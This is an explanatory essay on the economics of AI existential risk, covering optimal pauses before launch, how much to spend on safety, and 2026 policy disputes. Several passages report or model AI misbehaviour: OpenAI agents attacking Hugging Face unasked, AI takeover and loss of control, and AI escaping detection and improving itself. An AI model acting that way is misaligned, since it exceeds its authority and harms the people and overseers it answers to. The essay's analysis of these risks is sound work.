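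Suppose researchers halve the risk of extinction from launching AGI in the first three months after it exists, halve it again over the next year, and then reduce it by 10 percent a year. The best pause lasts 15 months whether the risk starts at 20 percent or 50 percent, but the risk at launch is 5 percent in the first case and 12.5 percent in the second. The length of the best pause depends more on when progress slows than on how dangerous the system still is.

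Bostrom also considers safety tests that dangerous systems fail more often than safe ones. With such tests, the best plan is to base the launch date on the results, launching early if they are good and continuing to work if they are bad. He notes that tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing to act on them.

The weakness of this proposal is that the pause would come when the technology is most valuable and competitors are close behind. Bostrom says the leading developer is currently ahead by a few months at most, so if it paused alone for 15 months, it would be overtaken. Governments could require a longer pause, but he lists many ways that could go wrong. Work could move to less careful countries or to the military, or a temporary ban could become permanent. Better chips and algorithms could also build up during a pause and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it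 ends. A pause that comes too early could reduce support for a later, more useful one. For these reasons, Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

Speeding up before AGI is also risky because the pause afterwards may never happen. If it doesn't, developers will have given up years of safety research for nothing.

### Future generations, other aims and consent

The most important objection is that the calculation leaves out everyone who would be born later. Defenders of the person-affecting view argue that a person who never exists cannot be harmed or deprived of anything, so saving people who are alive should come first. But the view also implies that extinction would be no loss if everyone stopped having children and lived happily to the end, which many people find very hard to accept.

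Even limited concern for the future lengthens the best wait. Suppose people value humanity's survival as highly as their own 1,400 years of life. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait rises from 9 to 17 years, and the risk at launch falls from 19 to 8 percent. If they value humanity's survival 100 times as highly, the best wait is 67 years, provided safety keeps improving and nothing else destroys humanity in the meantime. Bostrom argued in 2003 that if future generations count, even very long delays can be justified when they make extinction less likely.

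The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls Bostrom's explicit restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" because, he says, it lets Bostrom argue for haste and then disown the conclusion as a mere calculation. Bostrom has replied to critics that he does not consider the person-affecting view correct all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible view and deserves separate study. Philosophers often study views separately in this way, and governments do care more about living citizens than about distant generations. But Häggström has a point, because Bostrom's paper calls surgery the right analogy without mentioning that this depends on the person-affecting view.

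Häggström also argues that people want more than a long and pleasant life. He thinks most would reject even a 1 percent risk of extinction in exchange for living to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, but Bostrom has no direct evidence either, since nobody has ever chosen between 40 years and 1,400. Bostrom does consider people's concern for their families, but he expects its effects to roughly cancel out, because grandparents may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake and younger people may want to hurry for their parents' sake. This covers only relatives who are already alive. A person-affecting view could also count living people's wish for humanity to continue, but Bostrom's calculations do not.

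The gains may also be unequal. Bostrom mentions that the country which leads AI development could benefit more than others, but leaves the question aside. If only a tenth of people get the treatment that lets them live 1,400 years, and the rest still have 40, average life expectancy after a successful launch is 176 years and the break-even risk based on that average is 77 percent. But the nine-tenths who gain no extra years should accept no risk unless their lives improve in other ways.

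The surgery analogy is weakest on consent. A patient agrees to an operation, but a company that launches superintelligence also risks the lives of people who refused. Häggström thinks that requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban, but that the developers should at least have the support of a solid majority. Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent. He has since argued that working out the trade-offs is useful regardless of who should decide, and that the actual decision will probably not come from an ideal process. This is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but it does not give anyone the right to act on the result.

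### Pauses in Jones's model

Houlden adds pauses to Jones's simple model, with an AI that raises growth to 30 percent a year and initially carries an extinction risk of 1 percent a year. In one version, a six-month pause lowers the yearly risk to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause is worthwhile only if γ is low and either the planner discounts the future little or the risk falls to 0.9 percent. The largest gain is 3.3 percent of the discounted value of the future. In other cases the pause does slight harm, because it delays growth for too little extra safety.

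Houlden then lets the planner choose the length of the pause, and each year of pause lowers the yearly risk by 10 or 20 percent. In one case the planner pauses for 5 years, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.6 percent a year. With a lower discount rate, the planner pauses for 13 years and lowers it to 0.27 percent. The original post's finding that no pause was best in many other cases is unreliable. In August 2025 Houlden reported that the code had found local rather than global optima and that corrected code finds a pause optimal for some further parameter values, but the post still shows the old table. A program that makes only small changes to the length of the pause can stop at zero because a short pause does harm, and miss a longer pause that would be better than none.

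Houlden, like Bostrom, assumes that risk falls over time. He notes that a pause lowers risk only if someone uses it for safety research.

### Growing through a dangerous period

Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner reach nearly the opposite conclusion about growth in general. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), they argue that faster technological progress often lowers the total chance of catastrophe, even if it raises the risk for a while. Suppose humanity must pass through a period of dangerous weapons and poor defences, with a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year. If the period lasts 50 years, humanity has a 61 percent chance of surviving it. If technology advances twice as fast, the period lasts 25 years and the chance of survival rises to 78 percent. Stopping progress partway through would be the worst choice, because the yearly danger would then continue forever.

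Growth also makes societies richer, and richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety. As a result, risk in the model first rises and then falls. The gain from a modest acceleration is small. In one example, jumping ten years ahead raises the chance of long-term survival from about 65 to 65.7 percent.

This argument assumes that the danger comes from having a certain level of technology. If it comes from developing new technology, the result depends on how the yearly risk responds to speed:

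yearly risk ∝ (speed of progress)^ζ

Doubling the speed of progress halves the time spent at risk. If ζ is 1, as in Jones's model, the yearly risk doubles and the total risk stays the same. If ζ is 2, the yearly risk quadruples and the total doubles. Good policy can reduce this problem, because people may spend more on safety when progress is faster. Once society is already giving up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk in their model as long as ζ is below 1 + β ÷ (γ − 1), where β measures how strongly such sacrifices reduce risk. With β and γ both equal to 2, the limit is 3 instead of 1.

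Launching superintelligence looks more like the second kind of danger. In the model, all technology also speeds up together, including defences, so it does not support speeding up AI while safety research continues at its old pace. Trammell and Aschenbrenner stress that their result is not a reason to avoid regulating risky technologies, since stricter regulation is one of the main ways in which growth makes people safer. The newer version of their paper (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) describes a growth rate that minimises risk. This rate is usually above zero and may be high, but growth above it makes catastrophe more likely.

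The model also relies on good policy. A reader of Aschenbrenner's early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objected that rivalry can drive countries to build dangerous technology however rich they are. The philosopher David Thorstad made a related criticism of a later version. As Harris (2023) explains in *Summary*, Thorstad argued that the worst risks plausibly come from new technology rather than higher consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think their current model answers Thorstad because it lets technology itself raise the risk, but they accept that bad enough policy could reverse their result.

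### Harm that cannot be undone

Waiting can also be worthwhile because it gives society time to learn whether AI is dangerous, even if it doesn't make AI safer. Houlden points to a 2023 model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in which society learns about a new technology's risks over time and cannot fully reverse the harm once the technology is widely adopted. In that model, the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually.

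Suppose a technology is worth 100 if it is safe, but has a 5 percent chance of doing permanent damage of 1,000. Adopting it now has an expected value of 45 (0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000). If waiting a year reduces the benefit to 95 but reveals whether the technology is safe, waiting has an expected value of about 90 (0.95 × 95). But if people could limit the damage to 50 by switching the technology off at the first sign of trouble, adopting it now would be worth 92.5 (0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 50), slightly more than waiting. This supports early use where mistakes are easy to correct, such as in drafting letters, and delay where they are hard to correct.

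Acemoglu and Lensman also find that when a technology improves faster, it can be better to adopt it more slowly. If the possible damage grows with the technology's power, rapid progress makes it more harmful to discover the dangers too late. Their argument is weaker if people can discover the dangers only by using the technology, because then they learn little by waiting. Limited trials would help in that case, but only if a failure in the trial cannot spread beyond it.

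## How much to spend on reducing the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build advanced AI and estimates how much a country should spend to make it less dangerous. Under most of the assumptions he considers, the answer is at least 1 percent of GDP a year, or about $330 billion in the United States.

### From the price of a life to a share of GDP

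If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year's GDP per head, which was about $85,000 when Jones wrote. Spread over 20 years, it comes to roughly 5 percent of income a year. This is an upper limit, because no programme is likely to remove the whole risk.

To allow for that, Jones derives a formula for the best amount to spend:

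safety spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is measured in years of consumption. Average consumption is $56,000, so $10 million is about 180 years' worth. If effectiveness is 0.01, which Jones considers a cautious guess, and the risk is 1 percent, then

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

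In the fuller model, each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. The baseline is a 1 percent risk of extinction at the end of ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of this removable risk, and spending a second year's GDP would remove half of what was left. The optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent. If the initial risk is 0.5 percent, the optimal share is 8.3 percent.

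Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs. With future generations left out, the best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, and it was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs. It was zero in 33 percent, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. The baseline amount also falls to zero if the risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, or if spending is a fifth as effective.

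### Ten years of spending, one year of cost

The baseline result fails a simple check because each person would pay almost three times what the extra safety is worth to them. Spending 15.8 percent of $56,000 a year for ten years costs each person about $88,000. This lowers their risk of death by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million a life.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. In the paper's equations, ten years of spending reduce the risk, but only one year's cost is weighed against the value of life. The table applies the paper's formula to a wider range of risks, with and without correcting the mismatch.

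| Extinction risk over ten years | Best share of GDP each year, Jones's model | Best share, counting all ten years' cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% |

After the correction, spending is worthwhile only when the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent, and optimal spending would be zero in most of the simulations. The rough estimate also shrinks, because its 1.8 percent becomes a share of a single year's GDP, about $600 billion in total or $60 billion a year for a decade.

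The correction weakens Jones's claim that self-interest alone justifies spending 1 percent of GDP on a 1 percent risk. It matters less to people who think the risk is 5 or 10 percent, or who care about future generations. If people value a future population the size of today's as much as their own generation, optimal spending in the corrected model is about 5 percent of GDP even for a 1 percent risk. Jones repeated the 8 percent average in a January 2026 interview, according to Gilson (2026). The summary of the chapter version, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, published in September, suggests that spending 5 percent of GDP a year could be justified if the danger lies within two decades. Over two decades, that adds up to a full year's GDP, so if the risk is 1 percent, the spending would have to eliminate about 85 percent of it to be worth the cost.

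### What a billion dollars has to achieve

The corrected estimate of zero spending should not be taken literally either, because it depends on how much the first dollars reduce the risk. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so a billion dollars spent on safety pays for itself if it lowers the risk of extinction by one chance in 3.4 million. In Jones's baseline, the first billion lowers it by only about one chance in ten million. If the first billion lowered it by four times as much, some spending would be worthwhile at a 1 percent risk. A programme costing 1 percent of GDP for ten years, or $3.3 trillion, would have to lower the risk by about one chance in a thousand to pay for itself.

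Nobody has measured how much risk a dollar removes. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, New York Fed economist Danial Lashkari puts question marks beside the 0.01 in the rough sum. Effectiveness is far higher in the fuller model, at 0.275 in the baseline optimum, but that model describes spending on the scale of a whole country's output, which makes it a poor guide to a small field. The first few billion dollars could reduce risk unusually well because so much work remains undone, or badly because money cannot quickly produce experienced researchers.

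Good figures for current spending are scarce. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post written with AI's help, puts Jones's recommendation at $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year and the shortfall at more than a factor of 1,000. That implies spending below $290 million or $1.5 billion a year, depending on which end of the range one uses. This is thin evidence, and any total depends on what counts as safety, because work that makes a model follow instructions reliably also makes it easier to sell. But even $1.5 billion is a fortieth of the $60 billion a year from the corrected rough sum.

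A country may also be unable to buy safety separately from AI development. Lashkari notes that most proposals for reducing the danger would also affect how AI develops. The economist Joshua Gans goes further in *i think we will be ok*, writing that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI's improvement dramatically. If so, most of the loss would be the growth and medicine that people give up while they wait, which a research budget would leave out.

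*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) suggests that an AI company can reduce risk to some extent without delaying more capable models. The paper, by the economist Li Gan, models a company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research on more capable models. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the danger starts lower. More capable models arrive on the same dates as before, but customers get less service. These reductions are a calibrated model's estimates of what safety research could achieve if it works as assumed, not measurements of what it has achieved.

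The dollar value of a life is also debatable. Gans reports that the economist Judy Chevalier looked at what society spends on preventing asteroid impacts and inferred a value of only about $750,000 a life. With that figure, Jones's rough estimate falls by more than 90%. But governments may spend little on asteroids because they neglect rare disasters, in which case that spending is a poor guide to what they should spend on reducing AI risk.

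### The Covid-19 comparison

Jones supports the large figures with the precedent of Covid-19, which killed about 0.3 percent of Americans. The United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP as people cut back on economic activity to avoid infection. If a country will give up that much to limit a 0.3 percent risk, a similar sacrifice to limit a 1 percent risk from AI looks reasonable.

The comparison shows that people will accept large losses when they feel in danger. But Jones acknowledges that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount. A loss of 4 percent in one year equals 0.4 percent a year for a decade, well below the shares his model recommends. People who stayed at home were also protecting themselves from a disease whose deaths they could count, and they had good reason to think staying home would work.

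Lashkari makes a similar point about the nature of the threat, and suggests also comparing AI with climate change. The United States spends roughly 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP on limiting and preventing climate change, although its probabilities are easier to predict and its harms are more concrete. The comparison makes spending 1 percent of GDP on AI safety less outlandish, but gives little evidence about whether the money would reduce the risk.

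### Where the risk estimates come from

Jones's 1 percent is an assumption. Published estimates of the risk, from surveys, forecasting platforms and individuals, range from almost zero to almost 100 percent. Most of the figures for named people below come from an April 2026 table by Growiec and Prettner, who took them from the website of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development.

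| Source | Risk from AI |
|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | under 0.01% |
| "Superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records | 0.38% |
| Metaculus, a forecasting site, by 2100 | about 3% |
| Survey of 2,778 AI researchers, median | 5% or 10%, depending on the question |
| Toby Ord, philosopher, over a century | 10% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher | 20% |
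| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | 50% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, writer on AI risk | over 95% |

Some of these estimates cover only extinction, while others include futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. Ord's figure combines a 50 percent chance of human-level AI within a century with a 20 percent chance of catastrophe if it arrives. Most of the estimates also cover a much longer period than Jones's ten years. The Metaculus figure is about 0.4 percent a decade if spread evenly up to 2100, although people who expect very powerful AI soon would put much more of the danger in the next few years.

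Each method has a weakness. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, caution that researchers' answers in an earlier survey changed implausibly when the questions were slightly reworded. Lashkari quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich's complaint that such surveys approach the subject from an existential-risk perspective. Forecasters on Metaculus can safely predict survival, because nobody would be left to score their forecasts if humanity went extinct. Experts on how AI systems work may know little about how governments would respond to a dangerous one.

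These estimates are too far apart to settle whether to spend 2 or 15 percent of GDP, but they can support smaller decisions. If the risk is 0.01 percent, the upper limit of LeCun's estimate, removing all of it would be worth $340 billion to Americans, and removing a hundredth of it would be worth $3.4 billion. Even someone close to LeCun's view could therefore support a modest programme that reduces the risk. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's view should still reject an expensive programme if it is ineffective.

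Growiec and Prettner break the risk into steps, which helps to show where money might do most good. Transformative AI, which could do all economically valuable work better than people, arrives with probability p₁. It takes over the important decisions with probability p₂, and its goals conflict with human welfare from the start with probability p₃. If they don't, disaster can still follow later when people's needs change and the AI's goals cannot be corrected, which has probability p₄. The total risk is

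p₁ × p₂ × (p₃ + (1 − p₃) × p₄)

If every probability is 50 percent, the total risk is 19 percent. Halving the chance of a takeover lowers it to 9 percent. Halving the chance of bad initial goals lowers it only to 16 percent, because an AI with good goals can still go wrong later. But in this framework, preventing a takeover also means giving up explosive growth, which Growiec and Prettner think requires handing decisions to machines. They know of no expert estimates for the separate steps, so their numbers are only illustrations. Asking experts about each step would be more useful than collecting more estimates of the total, because each step calls for a different kind of spending.

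### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Wolfers brought the question to a wider audience with a September 2026 essay, *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?*, which applied cost-benefit analysis to AI safety. In a follow-up, he put the stakes in quadrillions or quintillions of dollars. Quadrillions is right at the usual dollar value of a life, which gives an American total of $3.4 quadrillion. Reaching a quintillion would require counting future generations or assuming that people become much richer. With stakes this large, even a small reduction in risk is valuable, but a programme must achieve some reduction to be worth anything.

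Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley base their case on particular programmes, which makes it easier to test. They use Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to calculate that an American has about a 1 percent chance of dying during the next decade in a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people. They propose a package of measures, including vaccine research, better detection of new diseases, arms control and AI safety research, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion over ten years.

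Shulman and Thornley assume that the package lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, which saves 181,500 American lives on average. Those lives are worth $646 billion, even when valued at only $7 million each and discounted at 7 percent a year for a decade. About 80 percent of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive, so the package passes the test even if future generations are ignored. They consider this an advantage, because voters would not accept the sacrifices that a policy based mainly on future generations could require.

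The 0.1-point figure is also a judgement, and if the true figure were 0.05, the package would not pay for itself on these cautious assumptions. The AI part has much more room for error. AI accounts for more than half of the risk in the calculation, but the package allows at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance, about 3 percent of the itemised cost. With the same low value for a life and high discount rate, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe by one in 65,000.

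## How companies, governments and critics argue about the trade

People who argue about AI in public rarely put numbers on its benefits or its risks. They name a benefit and a risk and say which is greater, and their opponents often have a different risk in mind. In 2026 "risk" could mean scams, mass unemployment, a fall in data-centre spending, Chinese leadership in AI or human extinction.

### The risks Altman would accept

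In his October interview with Politico, Sam Altman weighed hacks and scams against a benefit that was only partly economic. He fears that strict limits on access would shut people out of the power and "agency over the future they should have" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*). He said he understood the view that AI is so dangerous that a single lab should hold it and share out the gains, but called this "a completely unacceptable trade-off" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*). Anthropic replied that its proposed rules cover only frontier models, the most advanced systems, so Altman was rejecting something much stricter than his main rival had proposed.

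Altman's argument works well for scams, which are frequent, limited in size, and can be fought by banks and police as they learn how, but less well for rare, large harms. He expects people to do "orders of magnitude" more good than bad with AI, but counting good and bad uses is not very informative if their effects differ greatly in size. If a million people each gain $100 from AI and one hacker does $1 billion of damage, the good uses outnumber the bad by a million to one, and society is still $900 million worse off.

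Altman would accept "bounded risks" that people understand, but not catastrophic ones. Sunil reports that Altman called a 10 percent risk of AI killing people by the end of the decade unacceptable, and insisted that OpenAI had not taken such a risk and would not. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. The two men may be equally averse to risk and disagree only about the odds. But Altman also said that no lab has solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems share human values, so it is hard to see how anyone could know that the remaining risk is bounded. Rejecting a 10 percent risk also leaves open whether 2 or 5 percent would be acceptable. Jones's cutoffs for 10 percent growth lie in that range if γ is 2 or 3.

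OpenAI's actions have been more cautious than the interview suggests. In August it backed a California law that requires AI companies to publish safety plans and report any loss of control over a model, and asked the state to add monitoring of models during development.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

Dario Amodei expects larger benefits than most economists do, including cures for most major diseases within five to ten years. He weighs these against the risks of loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, June 2026) proposes rules modelled on those for aircraft. Independent testers would check every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a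 model that failed.

By September, Amodei also wanted a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and a group of OpenAI's agents had, without being asked, attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack did little economic damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar aims could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

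His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, as Anthropic has already committed to do. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Training would continue throughout, but more slowly.

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time. He believes an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. In Bostrom's model, waiting is better if the risk falls that fast, but Amodei's evidence that it would is his own judgement of what researchers can learn from current systems. By his own forecast, a year's delay would also mean that cures come too late for some patients.

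In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the question of whether AI's benefits are worth its risks. He says it treats AI as a roll of the dice with fixed odds, when the odds depend on how carefully people build it. He is right that choices change the odds, but some risk will remain after every precaution. Before each launch, someone still has to decide whether that risk is small enough.

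Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting Amodei or his competitors make that decision. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A rule that holds every company to the same speed hurts the leader least, because it also protects the lead. This does not make Amodei's argument wrong, but it is a good reason for someone outside the industry to set the pace, and Amodei himself asks for legislation.

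### Growth, jobs and China

The Trump administration has mostly treated slow progress as the danger. Vice-President JD Vance warned in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off, and that July the administration titled its AI plan *Winning the Race*. In this argument, the benefits are growth and national power, and the main risk is that China gets ahead.

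The administration's position moved somewhat in 2026. An executive order in June gave the government a larger role in AI, though a smaller one than Amodei wanted. In September, AI executives signed an agreement on voluntary standards at the White House, and the administration took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. These measures suggest that the administration cares about more than speed, but none of them lets it stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

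Economists have mostly weighed living standards against jobs. In July, Erik Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and two other economists organised a public letter with more than 200 other signatories, over half of them economists and more than a dozen of them Nobel laureates. *Prominent economists, tech executives call for new regulatory approach to AI* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the letter warns AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. The letter mentions "large-scale job displacement" as a risk and major gains in living standards as an opportunity. It asks policymakers for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions", which is broad enough that the investor Vinod Khosla and nearly two dozen employees of Anthropic and OpenAI signed too. The letter is good evidence that many economists now take very large effects seriously, but it shows little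 about which rules they would support.

Officials at the October meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank worried instead that investment in AI might falter. The IMF credited AI spending with softening the shock of higher energy prices, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI’s Promise vs Peril* (2026). A strict safety rule could raise the risk of an investment slowdown while reducing the risk Amodei fears, so a finance minister and an AI researcher who both want less risk could support opposite policies.

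### Safety without a slowdown

Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, makes the most detailed case against slowing AI down in *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*. He accepts that fraud, cyberattacks and disinformation are real and measurable, and wants more spent on security, testing and monitoring. But he sees no empirical basis for any probability of extinction, because extinction has never happened and no model derives a probability from what AI can do today. He compares the fear to an earlier one that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth.

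Castro is right that figures such as 10 percent are judgements, but the lack of data doesn't show that the risk is small. The comparison with the collider is also misleading. Physicists could point out that cosmic rays had been hitting the Earth and other bodies with greater energy for billions of years without destroying them, but nobody has a similar record for AI systems more capable than people.

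He also argues that extinction requires a long chain of events. An AI must become vastly more capable, acquire goals that conflict with ours, gain autonomy and resources, escape detection, and overcome every remaining obstacle. If each of these steps had a 10 percent chance, the whole chain would have a 1 in 100,000 chance. At 50 percent each, the chance would be 3 percent, and at 80 percent it would be 33 percent. The later steps also become more likely once the earlier ones have happened, since a vastly more capable system would be better at hiding. Researchers had shown parts of the chain in controlled settings, Castro writes, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were already operating outside such settings. Lesser disasters need fewer steps, and the attack on the internet that Amodei describes would not require an AI with the goal of harming anyone.

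Castro's best point is that capable AI can help with safety, for instance by finding security flaws before criminals do. If most safety research depends on better models, slowing their development also slows safety research. Amodei agrees that AI will be among the best tools for defence, but he thinks current models already give researchers more to study than they can handle. Who is right depends on whether safety researchers now need better models or more time.

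Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI. Castro and Amodei both oppose a pause, and they agree on testing and monitoring. In practice, they disagree on whether anyone should deliberately limit the pace of development.

### "A rival will build it anyway"

Companies use this argument about each other, and governments use it about China. Anthropic (2026) warns in its economic policy framework that any firm that slows down alone "simply cedes the market". Suppose two developers compete for a market worth 10 units. If both are careful, or both are fast, each gets 5. If only one is fast, it gets all 10. Each developer that goes fast also adds 3 percentage points to the chance of a disaster in which each would lose 100 units, so each developer's expected loss rises by 3 units. The table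 shows the first developer's expected payoff.

| First developer | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 5 | −3 |
| Fast | 7 | −1 |

The first developer gains 2 units by going fast, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both go fast and end up with −1, when they could have had 5. Each company therefore has as good a reason to want a rule that binds both as it has not to slow down alone.

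The argument that someone else would do the same also fails when the danger is large enough. If each fast developer added 6 percentage points of risk, a company would be better off by 1 unit if it were careful, whatever its rival did. A second reckless developer increases the risk for everyone, including the first, so a company cannot use this argument to excuse work that it expects to add substantially to the chance of its own destruction.

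Between countries, coming second may be much worse than getting nothing. Amodei says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Suppose the danger is still 6 points, but the slower country also loses 10 units. A country then does better by being careful if its rival is careful (5 against 4) and by being fast if its rival is fast (−7 against −16). Each side would slow down if it could trust the other to do so, which makes a reliable way to check what the other is doing very useful. Evaluators who work inside the companies could provide that check at home. A hotline with China is much weaker because it carries only what each government chooses to report.

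Competing companies have been more willing to cooperate than the argument implies. Altman backed Amodei's call for a slowdown on the day it appeared, and Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, also supported it. But a company gives up nothing by expressing support until it has to hold back a product, and Amodei warns that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without the government's help. The argument is also weak against rules that would barely slow development, such as a duty to report accidents.

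### What a safety rule would cost

Testing fees would be small. If an outside evaluation cost $50 million and companies submitted 40 models a year, the total would be $2 billion, about 0.3 percent of what the four largest hyperscalers are spending in 2026. Delay could cost far more. If AI adds half a percentage point a year to growth and a rule delays every gain by three months, American GDP is about 0.125 percent lower than it would be without the rule, a loss of $41 billion a year for as long as that growth continues.

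At the usual value of $10 million a life, the rule would justify the cost of the delay if it lowered the yearly chance of extinction by one in 83,000. If AI added 10 points a year to growth, the same delay would cost about $825 billion a year, and the rule would have to lower the risk by about one in 4,000. Both thresholds are far below the risks that Hubinger and Amodei describe, but a rule that added paperwork without lowering the risk would meet neither.

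The loss from delayed medicine could exceed the loss from delayed output. If AI will eventually save 100,000 American lives a year, a three-month delay would mean a one-time loss of 25,000 lives. At $10 million each, they are worth $250 billion, or about six years of the $41 billion loss. In his June essay, Amodei suggests speeding up drug approval separately. A drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulators, who could prepare now to accept AI simulations in place of some animal tests and experiments. That reform would be worth making with or without a slowdown, so it doesn't reduce the losses from a slowdown, but it could bring cures sooner without making the most dangerous systems more powerful.

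How much the rule delays AI's benefits also depends on whether it covers models that a company uses only internally. If it only requires a test before public release, customers have to wait, but the developer can use the new model to build the next one. If developers also had to wait three months before using each generation for their own research, the delays would add up to a year over four generations. But a rule that exempted internal use would not address the danger that AI improves itself faster than people can check it. The legislation that Amodei outlined in November includes a speed limit to prevent fully automated self-improvement.

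Regulators can also write bad rules. Amodei cites the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs, and says this is why Anthropic at first supported only laws that make companies disclose their safety practices. Early rules are likely to target the wrong danger, but waiting also carries a risk, known as the Collingridge dilemma. By the time people understand what a technology does, it may be too widespread to control easily, and it may already have done damage.

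### Whether accidents slow AI down

Some supporters of regulation reject the idea of a trade-off between safety and growth, arguing that safety promotes growth because accidents and distrust would slow the use of AI. There were signs of this in 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused AI training for two weeks. In the autumn, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. Voters have also blocked data centres in many places, which Amodei believes is partly an outlet for wider economic anxieties about AI.

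But the accidents do not appear to have reduced investment. The hyperscalers' spending kept rising steeply in the same summer quarter. Most of that money was probably committed before the attack, so a loss of trust might take longer to appear. Still, the evidence so far does not suggest that companies will suffer commercially for accidents that hurt few of their customers.

Amodei hopes that companies will compete on safety, which he calls a race to the top. He says that recruits often choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and that other companies become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits tell them so. Amodei has a stake in this account, but the mechanism is plausible for anything that employees or customers can see. It is weaker for dangers to outsiders. A bank, for example, will pay more for an AI that doesn't leak its records, but has much less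 reason to pay for one that refuses to help a terrorist design a virus.

### Who gains and who bears the risk

Altman's interview angered people partly because of who would make the trade. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, objected to "a handful of tech oligarchs" deciding for everyone else, and the AI sceptic Gary Marcus took the message to be "suck it up, so you can make us rich and powerful". Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Suppose a company expects $2 billion of profit from a new model that has a 1 percent chance of doing $300 billion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $3 billion, so society is better off without the model unless customers gain at least $1 billion beyond what they pay. The company will still release it if it doesn't have to pay for the damage.

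Liability would change that decision if the company could pay for all the damage. If it owns only $100 billion, it cannot pay more than that, so its expected bill is $1 billion and it still releases the model. Lawmakers could require insurance for the full amount, but insurers might refuse to cover it. A catastrophe might also leave nobody to sue. Liability therefore works much better for the hacks and scams that Altman is willing to accept than for the catastrophes he rejects.

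Taxes and wider ownership would share AI's gains, but a tax on profits would not by itself make AI safer, because it takes the same proportion from a careful company as from a reckless one. It could still make the trade fairer. According to Anthropic's framework, the central challenge is now to share growth rather than stimulate it. The company proposes investment accounts for all Americans, funded partly with shares in AI companies. Fortune (2026) reports that Donald Trump has also spoken of "giving back something to the public", which he said would make the public "very rich".

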